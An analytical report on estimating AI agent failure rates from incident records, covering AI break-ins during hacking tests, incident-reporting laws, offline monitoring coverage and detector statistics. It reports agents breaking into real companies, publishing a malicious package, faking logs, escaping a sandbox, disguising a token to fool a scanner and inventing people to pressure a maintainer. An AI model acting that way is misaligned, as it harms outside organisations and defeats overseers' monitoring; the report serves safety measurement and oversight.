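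In these tests, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other and left a connection open. The break-ins left different traces:

- In four runs, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company, copied credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Its written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the target as real in all four runs.
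- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. The package ran on 15 real systems within about an hour, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure.
- In one run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company had nothing to do with the test.

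All the evidence was in Anthropic's transcripts, but nobody had looked for it. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had yet to reach the third when it published its post. PyPI's security software had automatically removed the malicious package, but PyPI presumably had no reason to connect it with an AI test. The package may have been recorded only as malware, not as an AI incident.

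Hugging Face caught its intruders within days, but two other victims never caught theirs. A developer therefore can't conclude that its agents have left outside organisations alone just because none has complained.

### The empty record of 22 July

On 22 July, the day before the search, Anthropic had no recorded break-ins of this kind. An evaluator who applied the rule of three to the 141,006 runs would have calculated an upper bound of 21 break-ins per million runs. The search then found six runs with a break-in, or 43 per million, which is twice that bound.

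If the evaluator had set a limit of 50 per million, the tests would have passed comfortably while the incident list was empty. After the search, counting the six runs separately gives a 95% upper bound of 84 per million. Four of the runs shared a scenario and weren't independent, so counting the three incidents instead gives 55. Both bounds exceed the limit, although the tests were the same and Claude had done nothing new.

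The rule of three assumes complete records, but people had recorded none of the three incidents before the search. That is compatible with any probability of recording an incident from zero to about 63%, so the lack of recorded incidents couldn't set an upper limit on the true rate.

The new figures have weaknesses too. Anthropic's post doesn't report how many of the 141,006 runs had a live connection. If only 2,000 did, the rate among those would be six in 2,000, or 3,000 per million, which would be the better guide to what Claude does when a connection is open by mistake. The post also doesn't give the share of break-ins such a search would catch, so the count of three is a minimum.

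The search covered only hacking tests, so it would miss incidents in ordinary training tasks, which caused some of the earliest trouble at OpenAI. On 8 May, an agent that was supposed to fill in a spreadsheet tried to attack the package server because it couldn't open the linked files. Later that month, agents in a training run unrelated to the July break-in used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face.

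### A wave of disclosures

The break-ins in the table happened in every month from April to July, but all of them were disclosed between July and September. Someone who counted only disclosures would have seen nothing until July and then a sudden rise, and might have blamed that summer's new models.

Much of the apparent rise in incidents probably came from developers searching for them. Hugging Face's announcement helped OpenAI identify its agents' victim, and OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search. According to Matias and Zhang, other developers then quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. Because the chance that an incident would be found and reported rose within weeks, we can't tell from the disclosures whether agents were breaking out more often.

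Public catalogues can list incidents by the date they were disclosed instead of the date they happened. The OECD monitor's entry for the Anthropic cases, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), is dated 30 July, the day of the disclosure, and groups all three organisations together. An analyst studying how often agents break out each month must consult the developers' reports for the dates and the number of victims.

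### California's threshold

Several laws already require developers to report AI incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

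The definition excludes most of what happened in 2026. In LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published together with recommendations for California, the legal think tank describes four categories:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this results in death or injury;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this results in death or injury;
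- a catastrophic risk materialises, which means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody died or was injured in the Hugging Face hack, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The last category comes closest to applying, because some agents faked their logs. But the developer has to judge whether the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely, and Mission Local reports that deceptive behaviour counts only if it happens outside an evaluation. An official from the Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local adds that SB 53 didn't cover the Anthropic, Meta and German cases either.

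Whether the duty applied may also depend on computing power. LawAI points out that the public doesn't know whether the internal OpenAI model behind most of the attack exceeded 10²⁶ operations. If it didn't, the duty wouldn't have applied to that model even if somebody had died.

From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised annual report on the incidents it receives, according to CalMatters. If all developers reported only what the law requires, a report on the summer of 2026 would include none of the break-ins that officials and journalists placed below the reporting threshold.

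### The EU's threshold

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, but it's less clear that the law required this. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" without undue delay. It defines these as incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

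LawAI argues that only harm to property could plausibly fit the Hugging Face case, and lawyers seem to take that to mean damage to physical objects. The European Commission has tried to close this gap through its guidelines and the Code of Practice, which both extend the duty to serious cybersecurity breaches. Neither binds the courts, but OpenAI has signed the Code, and the Commission follows its own guidelines when it enforces the Act.

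A second difficulty is that the Act applies mainly to models on the EU market. The model that did most of the hacking was for internal research only. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, also took part, and LawAI considers it the more natural basis for the duty to report. If only internal models had been involved, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for not reporting.

In May, OpenAI's agents flooded the public registry for Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI didn't tell the AI Office about this incident, and it hasn't said whether it reported the Medicare breach. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain these differences in reporting. The number of reports the AI Office receives therefore depends on how each company reads the law, and would change if the Commission clarified a definition.

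### What New York will add

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The act also creates an office called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law.

A shorter deadline would have saved little time in Anthropic's case, because most of the delay came before anyone knew there was something to report. The company learned of its earliest break-ins about three months after they happened, and published them six days after it had identified all three. If New York's deadline runs from discovery, as California's does, it can shorten only the delay after discovery.

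Matias and Zhang object more broadly that the law selects models by what they cost to train, which is a weak indicator of how much freedom an agent has or which tools it can use. Developers who publish a model's weights may also be unable to see what happens when other people run it. Matias and Zhang propose that reporting should cover companies throughout the supply chain. They also want the state to make reporting cheaper, because the law gives some companies an incentive to avoid it.

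### GovAI's proposals

The most direct criticism of these laws came in September from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by developers, victims and government evaluators. None became public through a mandatory report. Regulators may know more than the public, since these reports can be confidential, but the OpenAI case shows that regulators don't always receive one.

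GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Including training, evaluation and internal use would bring nearly all the 2026 cases within the kinds of activity that developers have to examine. Reporting near misses could have provided an earlier warning. If OpenAI had been required to report the events of 27 June as a near miss, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, a day after the break-in at Hugging Face began. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June. A short deadline is therefore much more useful for near misses than for completed break-ins. But the staff who let the 27 June run continue would first have had to recognise it as a near miss.

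Other proposals would make failures easier to trace. GovAI calls for more reliable ways to attribute an action to a particular agent, and for rules on which data developers must keep. With better attribution, PyPI might have known that the malicious package came from an AI test. Retention rules matter because Anthropic could search only the old runs whose transcripts it still had. LawAI also recommends that California require developers to preserve evidence of an incident for five years.

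GovAI also proposes independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. These investigations could examine the questions that METR and Redwood had to leave out. It suggests testing a "safe harbour", a rule that protects companies from some penalties if they report early and candidly. Developers would have to plan how to fix each failure, and regulators would follow up and make sure that other companies learn from it.

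These measures would mainly improve what happens after somebody notices a failure. Addressing a case like Anthropic's would take a duty to look for failures. LawAI proposes requiring reasonable detection procedures, so that a company can't avoid reporting by not checking. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI has also asked California to have SB 53 require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security.

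California may change its threshold, as executive order N-9-26 directs a state agency to recommend a new definition that covers incidents like the one at Hugging Face. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published on 10 November, argues that California's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill proposed in July, would require developers to report incidents from the day their training crosses a computing threshold, regardless of their revenue.

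### The case for narrow thresholds

There are good reasons not to make every incident reportable. California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the state never meant SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that companies could end up supplying data that satisfies the law without helping anyone understand the problem.

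Near misses add to this worry, because developers run hacking tests to see what their models will try. If 1% of the runs Anthropic reviewed had contained a blocked attempt to leave the test environment, a broad rule would have required about 1,400 reports from those tests alone. A small state office might overlook the few that mattered, much as OpenAI's staff let the June alert pass.

Narrow definitions also tend to produce more consistent records. Two companies will usually agree on whether someone died, but they may disagree on whether an agent's failed attack was a near miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which counts near misses as incidents, notes that experts had no consensus on the definition as of July 2025.

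A reporting rule can be consistent without using deaths as the trigger. LawAI wants developers to report observable events, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, whether or not anyone is harmed. The Hugging Face break-in would qualify, and nobody would have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. Blocked attempts are far more common, so a regulator could ask for a monthly count of them and the number of runs, much as NHTSA allows monthly reports of minor crashes. This would keep the paperwork manageable and give evaluators a denominator for calculating rates. Of the 2026 disclosures, only Anthropic's came close to providing one.

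## Systematic detection in public posts and developers' logs

A reporting law can only capture failures that somebody has noticed, while systematic detection can also find failures nobody has noticed. Outsiders can search users' public posts. Developers can search their own logs, which contain far more, but they publish only part of what they find.

### Screenshots on X

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for signs of "scheming", which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing misaligned goals. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be misaligned without being covert. For example, one agent that was blocked from deleting files found another way to delete them, against its user's wishes.

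The search had four stages:

1. The researchers collected posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. This gave 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep doubtful ones. This left 183,420 posts.
3. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, read each remaining post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence, such as a screenshot, that scheming-related behaviour was more likely than an ordinary error. 895 posts scored 5 or more.
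4. Software merged posts that described the same event, and the researchers checked 14 widely shared cases individually. This left 698 incidents.

The 183,420 posts, which the paper's abstract calls "transcripts", are better understood as candidates, since only about one in 200 passed the scoring. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest passing score, so a threshold of 6 would have left 182.

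No incident scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Most of the harm in the other cases was minor or reversible, although one agent deleted a production system that held two and a half years of students' work.

Two experts rated 52 of the posts by hand to check the scoring. Their agreement with each other was 0.70 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. Claude's agreement with their consensus was 0.77, which the researchers describe as exceeding the agreement between humans. That comparison favours the model, because the average of two people's scores is less erratic than either person's own.

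### A fivefold rise without a failure rate

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. More talk about misbehaving AI therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole increase.

The increase could have other explanations, as could the rise in reports about a medical device. If people used AI agents three times as much in the last month as in the first, and were 1.6 times as likely to post a screenshot when one misbehaved, recorded incidents would rise almost fivefold with no change in the failure rate. Both changes are plausible, since developers released several new agents during those months. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention wider use and changes in reporting as possible causes, and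 their statistical tests rule out chance but neither of these.

The study also can't give a failure rate for any single month, because nobody knows how many agent sessions X users ran. Even with that number, an evaluator would need to know what share of failures people post. Company developers often can't share screenshots because of confidentiality, and people who use AI outside the technology industry are less likely to be on X. The search probably also misses the most successful scheming, because users don't notice it and so have nothing to post.

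If the evidence is genuine, the 698 incidents are a lower bound on what happened. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that users can't alter the chats behind shared links but can fake screenshots. The researchers instructed Claude to give lower scores to jokes, promotions and implausible claims, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The search still adds to the public catalogues, since the AI Incident Database had included only a small fraction of these incidents.

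### What Anthropic monitors

Developers use AI agents for much of their own research and engineering. Some developers have a second language model read transcripts of what the agents did, flag suspicious actions and pass them to human reviewers. This is called offline monitoring because it happens after the agent has acted. GovAI knows of only two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published information about their offline monitoring (*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*).

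Coverage can vary widely within one company, according to figures from Anthropic's risk report for February to July 2026, as summarised in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
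| High-impact actions by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A further filter removes false alarms, and about 50 cases a week reach researchers for manual review.

Random sampling has a big advantage over complaints because the developer chooses the sampling probability and therefore knows it. If a monitor finds two harmful requests in a random 0.2% of traffic, there were probably about 1,000 in all. But a small sample leaves a wide margin of error. The 95% upper bound for two cases is 6.3, or 3,150 across all traffic. Even if the monitor never misses a harmful request and finds none in the sample, the upper bound for all traffic is 1,500.

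Sampling is also a poor way to catch a particular incident. If an agent makes 100 requests during a task and the monitor checks each with a probability of 0.2%, it has an 18% chance of checking at least one request, but only a 0.2% chance of checking the one that did the damage. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that contributed to Anthropic's higher rating for misalignment risk all occurred in traffic sampled at this rate.

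Anthropic did not log or monitor some AI use. In one such case, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. People noticed because the jobs were gone, and perhaps nobody would have noticed if the agent had copied files instead. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

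A log can also be empty because a fault stopped the recording. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters against biological-weapons misuse didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors rated Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people produced roughly 133 million exchanges there. The setting that disabled blocking also disabled the logging of flags, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

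The flags showed no problems for eleven months. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept. The search flagged 62, not counting deliberate safety tests, and according to ai.rud.is the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. This result is much better evidence than the empty log, although its strength depends on how many harmful exchanges the search would have caught.

### What the published figures leave out

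A harmful action reaches a record only if it passes every stage of the monitoring pipeline. Suppose a company monitors 25% of an agent's actions, the monitor flags 80% of the harmful ones it reads, the next filter keeps 75% of those, and human reviewers recognise 90% of what they receive. The capture probability is then

**0.25 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.135**

or about one in seven. If the company monitors only 0.2% of the actions, it falls to about one in 900.

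GovAI objects that the companies don't publish enough of these numbers. Both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might do. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag such transcripts, but not how often the flagged ones then pass the later filters and reach a person. In the example above, this would mean publishing the 80% and omitting the 75%.

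OpenAI has reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, which is a sensitivity of 100% measured against employee reports. GovAI points out that this figure means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. A monitor could flag all of those cases and still miss most of the subtle ones.

The same difficulty affects OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods. The model was told to post some results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results publicly on GitHub. Another time, it split an access token into two disguised pieces so that a scanner wouldn't recognise it.

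OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of an agent's actions instead of judging each one separately. OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and staff judged all the missed ones to be low severity. OpenAI doesn't report the number of tasks, catches, misses or false alarms. The test also used only failures that OpenAI already knew about, so it can't show how well the monitor would detect kinds of failure that nobody had noticed.

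The severity ratings may also be unreliable. One "low-severity" action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out. In another, the model tried and failed to log in to other employees' machines. If reviewers rated these actions low because they caused no harm, the ratings have the outcome bias described earlier.

OpenAI added that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. It published this on 20 July 2026, the same day its staff found the stolen Hugging Face credentials. The statement is consistent with that discovery, because the break-in came from hacking tests rather than this deployment. But readers could easily mistake a clean record in one monitored activity for a clean record across the whole company.

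### The 122 runs at the UK AI Security Institute

An outside evaluator can do better when it controls the test and keeps every transcript. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two simulated computer networks. It ran seven models on the networks, for a total of 122 runs, and asked each model to solve a hacking challenge.

On 28 July, a general security alert flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. They stopped the tests, then searched all 122 runs with automated scanning and expert reading. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in ten runs. Counting only the run found through the alert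 would have given a rate of one in 122 instead of ten in 122.

In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. AISI knew the total number of runs and searched every one, so this is a true failure rate, which the X study could not provide. But it averages very different models.

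| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% (11%–35%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% (0.5%–15%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% (0%–8%) |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% (4.5%–14.4%) |

The overall rate of 8.2% depends on how many runs AISI did with each model. It would probably have been closer to 21% if AISI had used Mythos 5 for every run, and about 1% if it had left that model out.

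The rate also depends on the test conditions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It hadn't told them to use the open internet only to fetch tools, or to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge seem impossible to solve without going beyond the task. AISI thinks this probably encouraged the behaviour, although some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. Customers use these models with the filters on and mostly for other work, so the rate in customer use could be far lower.

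The interval is probably too narrow even for the test itself, because it assumes the runs were independent. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Some of the ten runs may therefore have gone wrong only because an earlier run did.

### When the detector is wrong

All these searches except the expert reading at AISI rely on software to identify failures. The software misses some real failures, which lowers its sensitivity, and flags some harmless cases, which lowers its specificity. When failures are rare, even a detector with excellent specificity can produce mostly false alarms, because harmless cases far outnumber failures.

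Suppose the chatbot company runs a detector over a million sessions, and it flags 1,200. Tests suggest a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. The flags have two sources:

**flags = sensitivity × failures + (1 − specificity) × harmless sessions**

Dividing by the number of sessions and solving for the failure rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

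**true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

The flagged share is 0.0012, so the true rate is 0.0002 ÷ 0.799, or about 250 failures per million sessions. The detector flagged 200 of these and missed 50. The other 1,000 flags were false alarms.

The result is extremely sensitive to the specificity.

| Specificity | False alarms | Real failures flagged | Estimated failures |
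|---|---|---|---|
| 99.88% | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| 99.90% | 1,000 | 200 | 250 |
| 99.92% | 800 | 400 | 500 |

Changing the specificity by 0.02 percentage points either doubles the estimate or reduces it to zero. An error in the sensitivity has much less effect here. With a specificity of 99.9%, lowering the sensitivity from 80% to 70% only raises the estimate from 250 to 286.

To measure specificity to within a hundredth of a percentage point, the company would have to run the detector on about 380,000 sessions it already knew to be harmless. Having people read the 1,200 flags would take much less work. If they confirm 200, the company can ignore the false alarms and divide 200 by the detector's sensitivity of 80%, which again gives 250. This works as long as the readers judge the flags correctly.

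In the X study, false alarms could account for all 895 posts that passed if Claude had wrongly given a score of 5 or more to 0.5% of the 183,420 posts. The test on 52 posts was far too small to rule that out. Even if all 52 had been harmless and scored correctly, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 6% on the false-alarm rate.

False alarms are a less likely explanation for the rise. If Claude made them at a constant rate per post, they would have grown 1.7-fold, in line with the number of posts it read. If 30 of the 65 incidents in the first month were false alarms, about 51 would have been false alarms in the last month, and real incidents would have risen from 35 to 268, or nearly eightfold. But the rate may not have been constant. As more people used coding agents, they probably posted more screenshots of ordinary mistakes that look like scheming.

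AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* used a language model to search transcripts of hacking challenges for actions outside the rules, such as attacking the software that ran the test. Every model had attempted such actions in some runs. AISI adjusted the detector several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how many cases it missed by using examples of cheating that people had found.

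AISI presents its results as lower bounds because the detector may miss some cheating. They are lower bounds only if the detector raises few false alarms. AISI couldn't have relied on the models' own accounts instead. When asked, the models didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

### Measuring what a detector misses

Reading the flagged cases shows how many are real failures, but not how many failures went unflagged. There are several ways to estimate that number, each with a different weakness.

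The company can estimate what share of failures its monitoring catches by inserting 100 dangerous answers into its logs and counting how many reach a human reviewer who recognises them. If 80 do, the capture probability for monitored sessions is about 80%, with a 95% interval of 71% to 87%. The reviewers shouldn't know which cases are planted, or they may read more carefully than usual.

The result applies to real failures only if the planted ones resemble them, as GovAI stresses. A company that writes its own examples will tend to write failures it has already thought of, which are probably the ones its detector is best at finding. An outsider may think of others. An employee of the research organisation METR spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

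**Reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases** uses real failures, so nobody has to guess what they look like, but it takes a lot of reading when failures are rare. In the example, the detector missed 50 failures among nearly a million unflagged sessions. Someone who reads 1,000 of those sessions at random has a 95% chance of finding no failures. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with as many as about 3,000 missed failures.

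The company can save effort by reading mainly the sessions where failures are most likely. Suppose all 50 missed failures are among the 30,000 sessions in which customers asked about product safety. A random sample of 3,000 of these should contain about five failures. Multiplying five by ten gives the right total, but because of chance, finding five would be consistent with any total from 16 to 117. The company should also read some of the other sessions, in case it was wrong about where the failures are.

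People overlook failures too, so the company can have two people read the same sample independently and estimate how many they both missed. Suppose one finds 20 dangerous answers and the other finds 15, including 12 that both found. The capture–recapture formula gives an estimated total of 20 × 15 ÷ 12, or 25. Together they found 23, so they both missed about two. This only works if the reviewers agree on what counts as dangerous.

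Different kinds of detector can serve the same purpose. AISI's network alert responded to traffic, while its later search covered transcripts, so a failure that one missed wasn't necessarily hard for the other to find.

The methods work best in combination. Checking the detector with planted failures takes little enough effort to do every week, and occasionally reviewing a large sample of unflagged cases can show whether the planted failures were realistic. Models may also behave differently when monitored, and if they do, testing the detector won't show how they behave unmonitored.

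Whichever method a company uses, it should publish the result for each type of activity. GovAI recommends that developers report the share of output they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate. Multiplying these three shares gives an estimate of the capture probability. GovAI also wants developers to report how long detection takes. A monitor that finds every break-in after three months is good enough for estimating a rate but too slow to stop an attack.

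### New detectors, new counts

When a developer changes its detector, the number of recorded failures can change even if the AI system's behavior does not. Anthropic extended its offline monitoring in August 2026 to most other forms of agent use inside the company, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. If it records more incidents in the autumn than in the spring, the wider monitoring may be the reason. Raising the share of some activity that a monitor checks from 0.2% to 25% would by itself produce 125 times as many flags.

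Improving a detector can also make its count fall. If the chatbot company raises its detector's specificity from 99.90% to 99.92% and the number of real failures stays at 250, the flags drop from 1,200 to 1,000. A manager who saw only the flags might report a 17% improvement in safety. OpenAI has kept adjusting its new monitor to interrupt its staff less often, so fewer interruptions wouldn't show that the model had become safer.

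The best protection is to run both detectors on the same stored sessions. If the old detector finds 40 confirmed failures of one kind in last year's logs and the new one finds 80, the company can halve this year's count of those failures before comparing it with last year's published figure. Better still, it can use the new detector for both years. Shaffer Shane and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring all their posts with the same model. If a company has deleted its old logs, it can still run the two detectors side by side for a few months before retiring the old one.

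### Privacy

Searching logs means reading what people wrote, some of it private. The X study used public posts, and the researchers removed usernames and used only language models that don't keep the text for training. A developer's logs are much more sensitive because the people in them didn't choose to make that text public.

The most useful information for an investigation is often the most private. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* gives as examples an agent's written reasoning and browser history, which public incident reports usually leave out. It recommends that developers keep such records and give them to investigators on request, so that they don't have to appear in a public report.

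Privacy also limits how long developers can keep their logs. Some business customers have agreements that Anthropic will store none of their data. According to ai.rud.is, the company now intends to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, because some attacks are made up of many requests that each look harmless. Anthropic has caught several real attacks only by comparing requests over time. But 30 days would have been too short for the agent break-ins that developers discovered three months after they happened.

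Random sampling helps here, since a company that needs only a failure rate can read 3,000 sessions and leave the rest unread. Catching every serious incident requires a permanent search of all sessions, and a customer who accepts sampling for statistics might reasonably object to that.

Anthropic acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable its monitoring, but describes them only in the unpublished version of its report, to keep them out of search engines and training data. This precaution is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from judging how much those weaknesses lower the capture probability.

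### Cost

Software can read far more than people can, but someone still has to review what it flags. One of Anthropic's searches covered 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. At one minute each, the flagged transcripts would take a person about 77 working years to read, so Anthropic had its own models do much of the work. Few other developers could afford such a search. Even so, Anthropic didn't find one January incident until August.

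Limited time for human review can also distort the count. A team that can review 50 cases a week will tend to set its filter to let through about 50. If failures double, the team may make the filter stricter, which keeps the number of reviewed cases the same. An evaluator who sees a steady number of reviewed cases should therefore ask how many cases the monitor flagged before filtering and whether anyone changed the threshold.

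## Setting a margin from an uncertain failure rate

An evaluator who can bound both the recorded rate and the capture probability has enough to set a safety margin, but the order of the steps matters. Someone who already knows the count can easily find a definition or a limit that lets the system pass. The procedure therefore starts with the choices that shouldn't depend on the data:

1. Fix what counts as a failure and the highest acceptable rate.
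2. Establish the exposure, counting only the versions and uses that the decision is about.
3. Remove duplicates and false alarms from the list, and put an upper bound on the recorded rate.
4. Put a lower bound on the capture probability, using evidence from outside the list, and divide the first bound by it.
5. Allow for expected changes in the model and in how people use it.
6. Compare the result with the limit.

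### Two failures in a million sessions

Suppose the evaluator of the cleaning-products chatbot now accepts at most 100 dangerous answers per million sessions instead of 50. The chatbot has handled a million sessions, and the list contains two genuine, distinct failures. The 95% upper bound on the recorded rate is 6.3 per million.

Nobody has measured what share of dangerous answers customers report. The evaluator assumes a capture probability of at least 5%, which gives a bound of 6.3 ÷ 0.05, or 126 per million, so the company hasn't shown that the chatbot meets the limit. The chatbot may still be safe, and it would have passed with a capture probability of 6.3%. If the company waited for ten million sessions and recorded 20 failures, the bound would fall to 58 per million, but this would take ten times as long and the bound would still depend on the assumed 5%.

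The company measures reporting instead. It recruits 40 volunteers to ask a copy of the chatbot ordinary household questions, plants one dangerous answer in each session, and corrects it before anyone can act on it. Twelve volunteers report the answer without being asked. The best estimate of the capture probability is therefore 30%, but with only 40 trials the true value could be a good deal lower.

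| Confidence in the count | Confidence in the capture | Capture is at least | Upper bound per million | Joint confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 18.3% | 34 | at least 90% |
| 95% | 97.5% | 16.6% | 38 | at least 92.5% |
| 97.5% | 97.5% | 16.6% | 44 | at least 95% |

The chatbot passes in every row. The limit is nearly three times the upper bound in the first row and 2.3 times in the last.

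The best estimate of the true rate is 2 ÷ 0.3, or about 7 per million, so the margin between the estimate and the limit is 93 per million. At 95% joint confidence, errors in the count and the capture probability could account for up to 37 of that. The other 56 has to cover everything the calculation leaves out.

The most important omission is the possibility that customers report real dangerous answers less often than volunteers reported the planted ones. Volunteers may be more alert than customers, and a company may plant mistakes that are too obvious. At 95% confidence, the chatbot passes only if the customers' reporting rate is at least 44% of the volunteers' rate.

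Suppose 20 of the planted answers were obvious and 20 were convincing, and volunteers reported 11 of the obvious ones and one of the convincing ones. The capture probability for convincing answers could then be as low as 0.13%. If the chatbot's real mistakes are mostly convincing, the upper bound is about 5,700 per million. The company should therefore copy its planted answers from real incidents where it can, and report the results for each kind separately.

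### Changes in the model and its use

An update can use up much of the remaining margin. Suppose the company updated the chatbot after 700,000 sessions, and both failures came before the update. If only the 300,000 sessions since then count, the chatbot still passes, but the upper bound at 95% joint confidence is 74 per million, compared with 44 for the whole record.

A change in customers' questions can matter more. Suppose all the dangerous answers come from the 3% of sessions about product safety, and an advertising campaign triples that share. The bound of 44 rises to 131, and the chatbot fails even though the model hasn't changed. The evaluator can calculate in advance that the approval stops being valid once product safety makes up about 7% of sessions. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have to report this kind of condition along with their margin.

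The limit on the failure rate may need to change as the number of sessions grows, even though the growth doesn't change the rate itself. If the evaluator chose a limit of 100 per million to keep dangerous answers below 100 a year, three million sessions a year would lower the limit to 33 per million.

### Fixed factors and upper bounds

The chatbot's margin came from a statistical upper bound. A simpler method is to multiply the estimate by a fixed safety factor, as engineers do for cables. With a factor of ten, two recorded failures per million become 20, and the chatbot passes. Anyone can check this calculation, and a company can't get a better result by searching for a more favourable statistical model.

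But the probability that an incident is recorded varies far more than the strength of cables, from over a third for hospitals in 2018 to about one in 670,000 for chatbots' bad answers about self-harm. A safety factor large enough for the chatbot records would make almost any system with a recorded failure look unacceptable. A fixed factor also doesn't depend on the amount of data. If no failures have been recorded, multiplying the observed failure rate by ten still gives zero, even if the chatbot has handled only 50 sessions.

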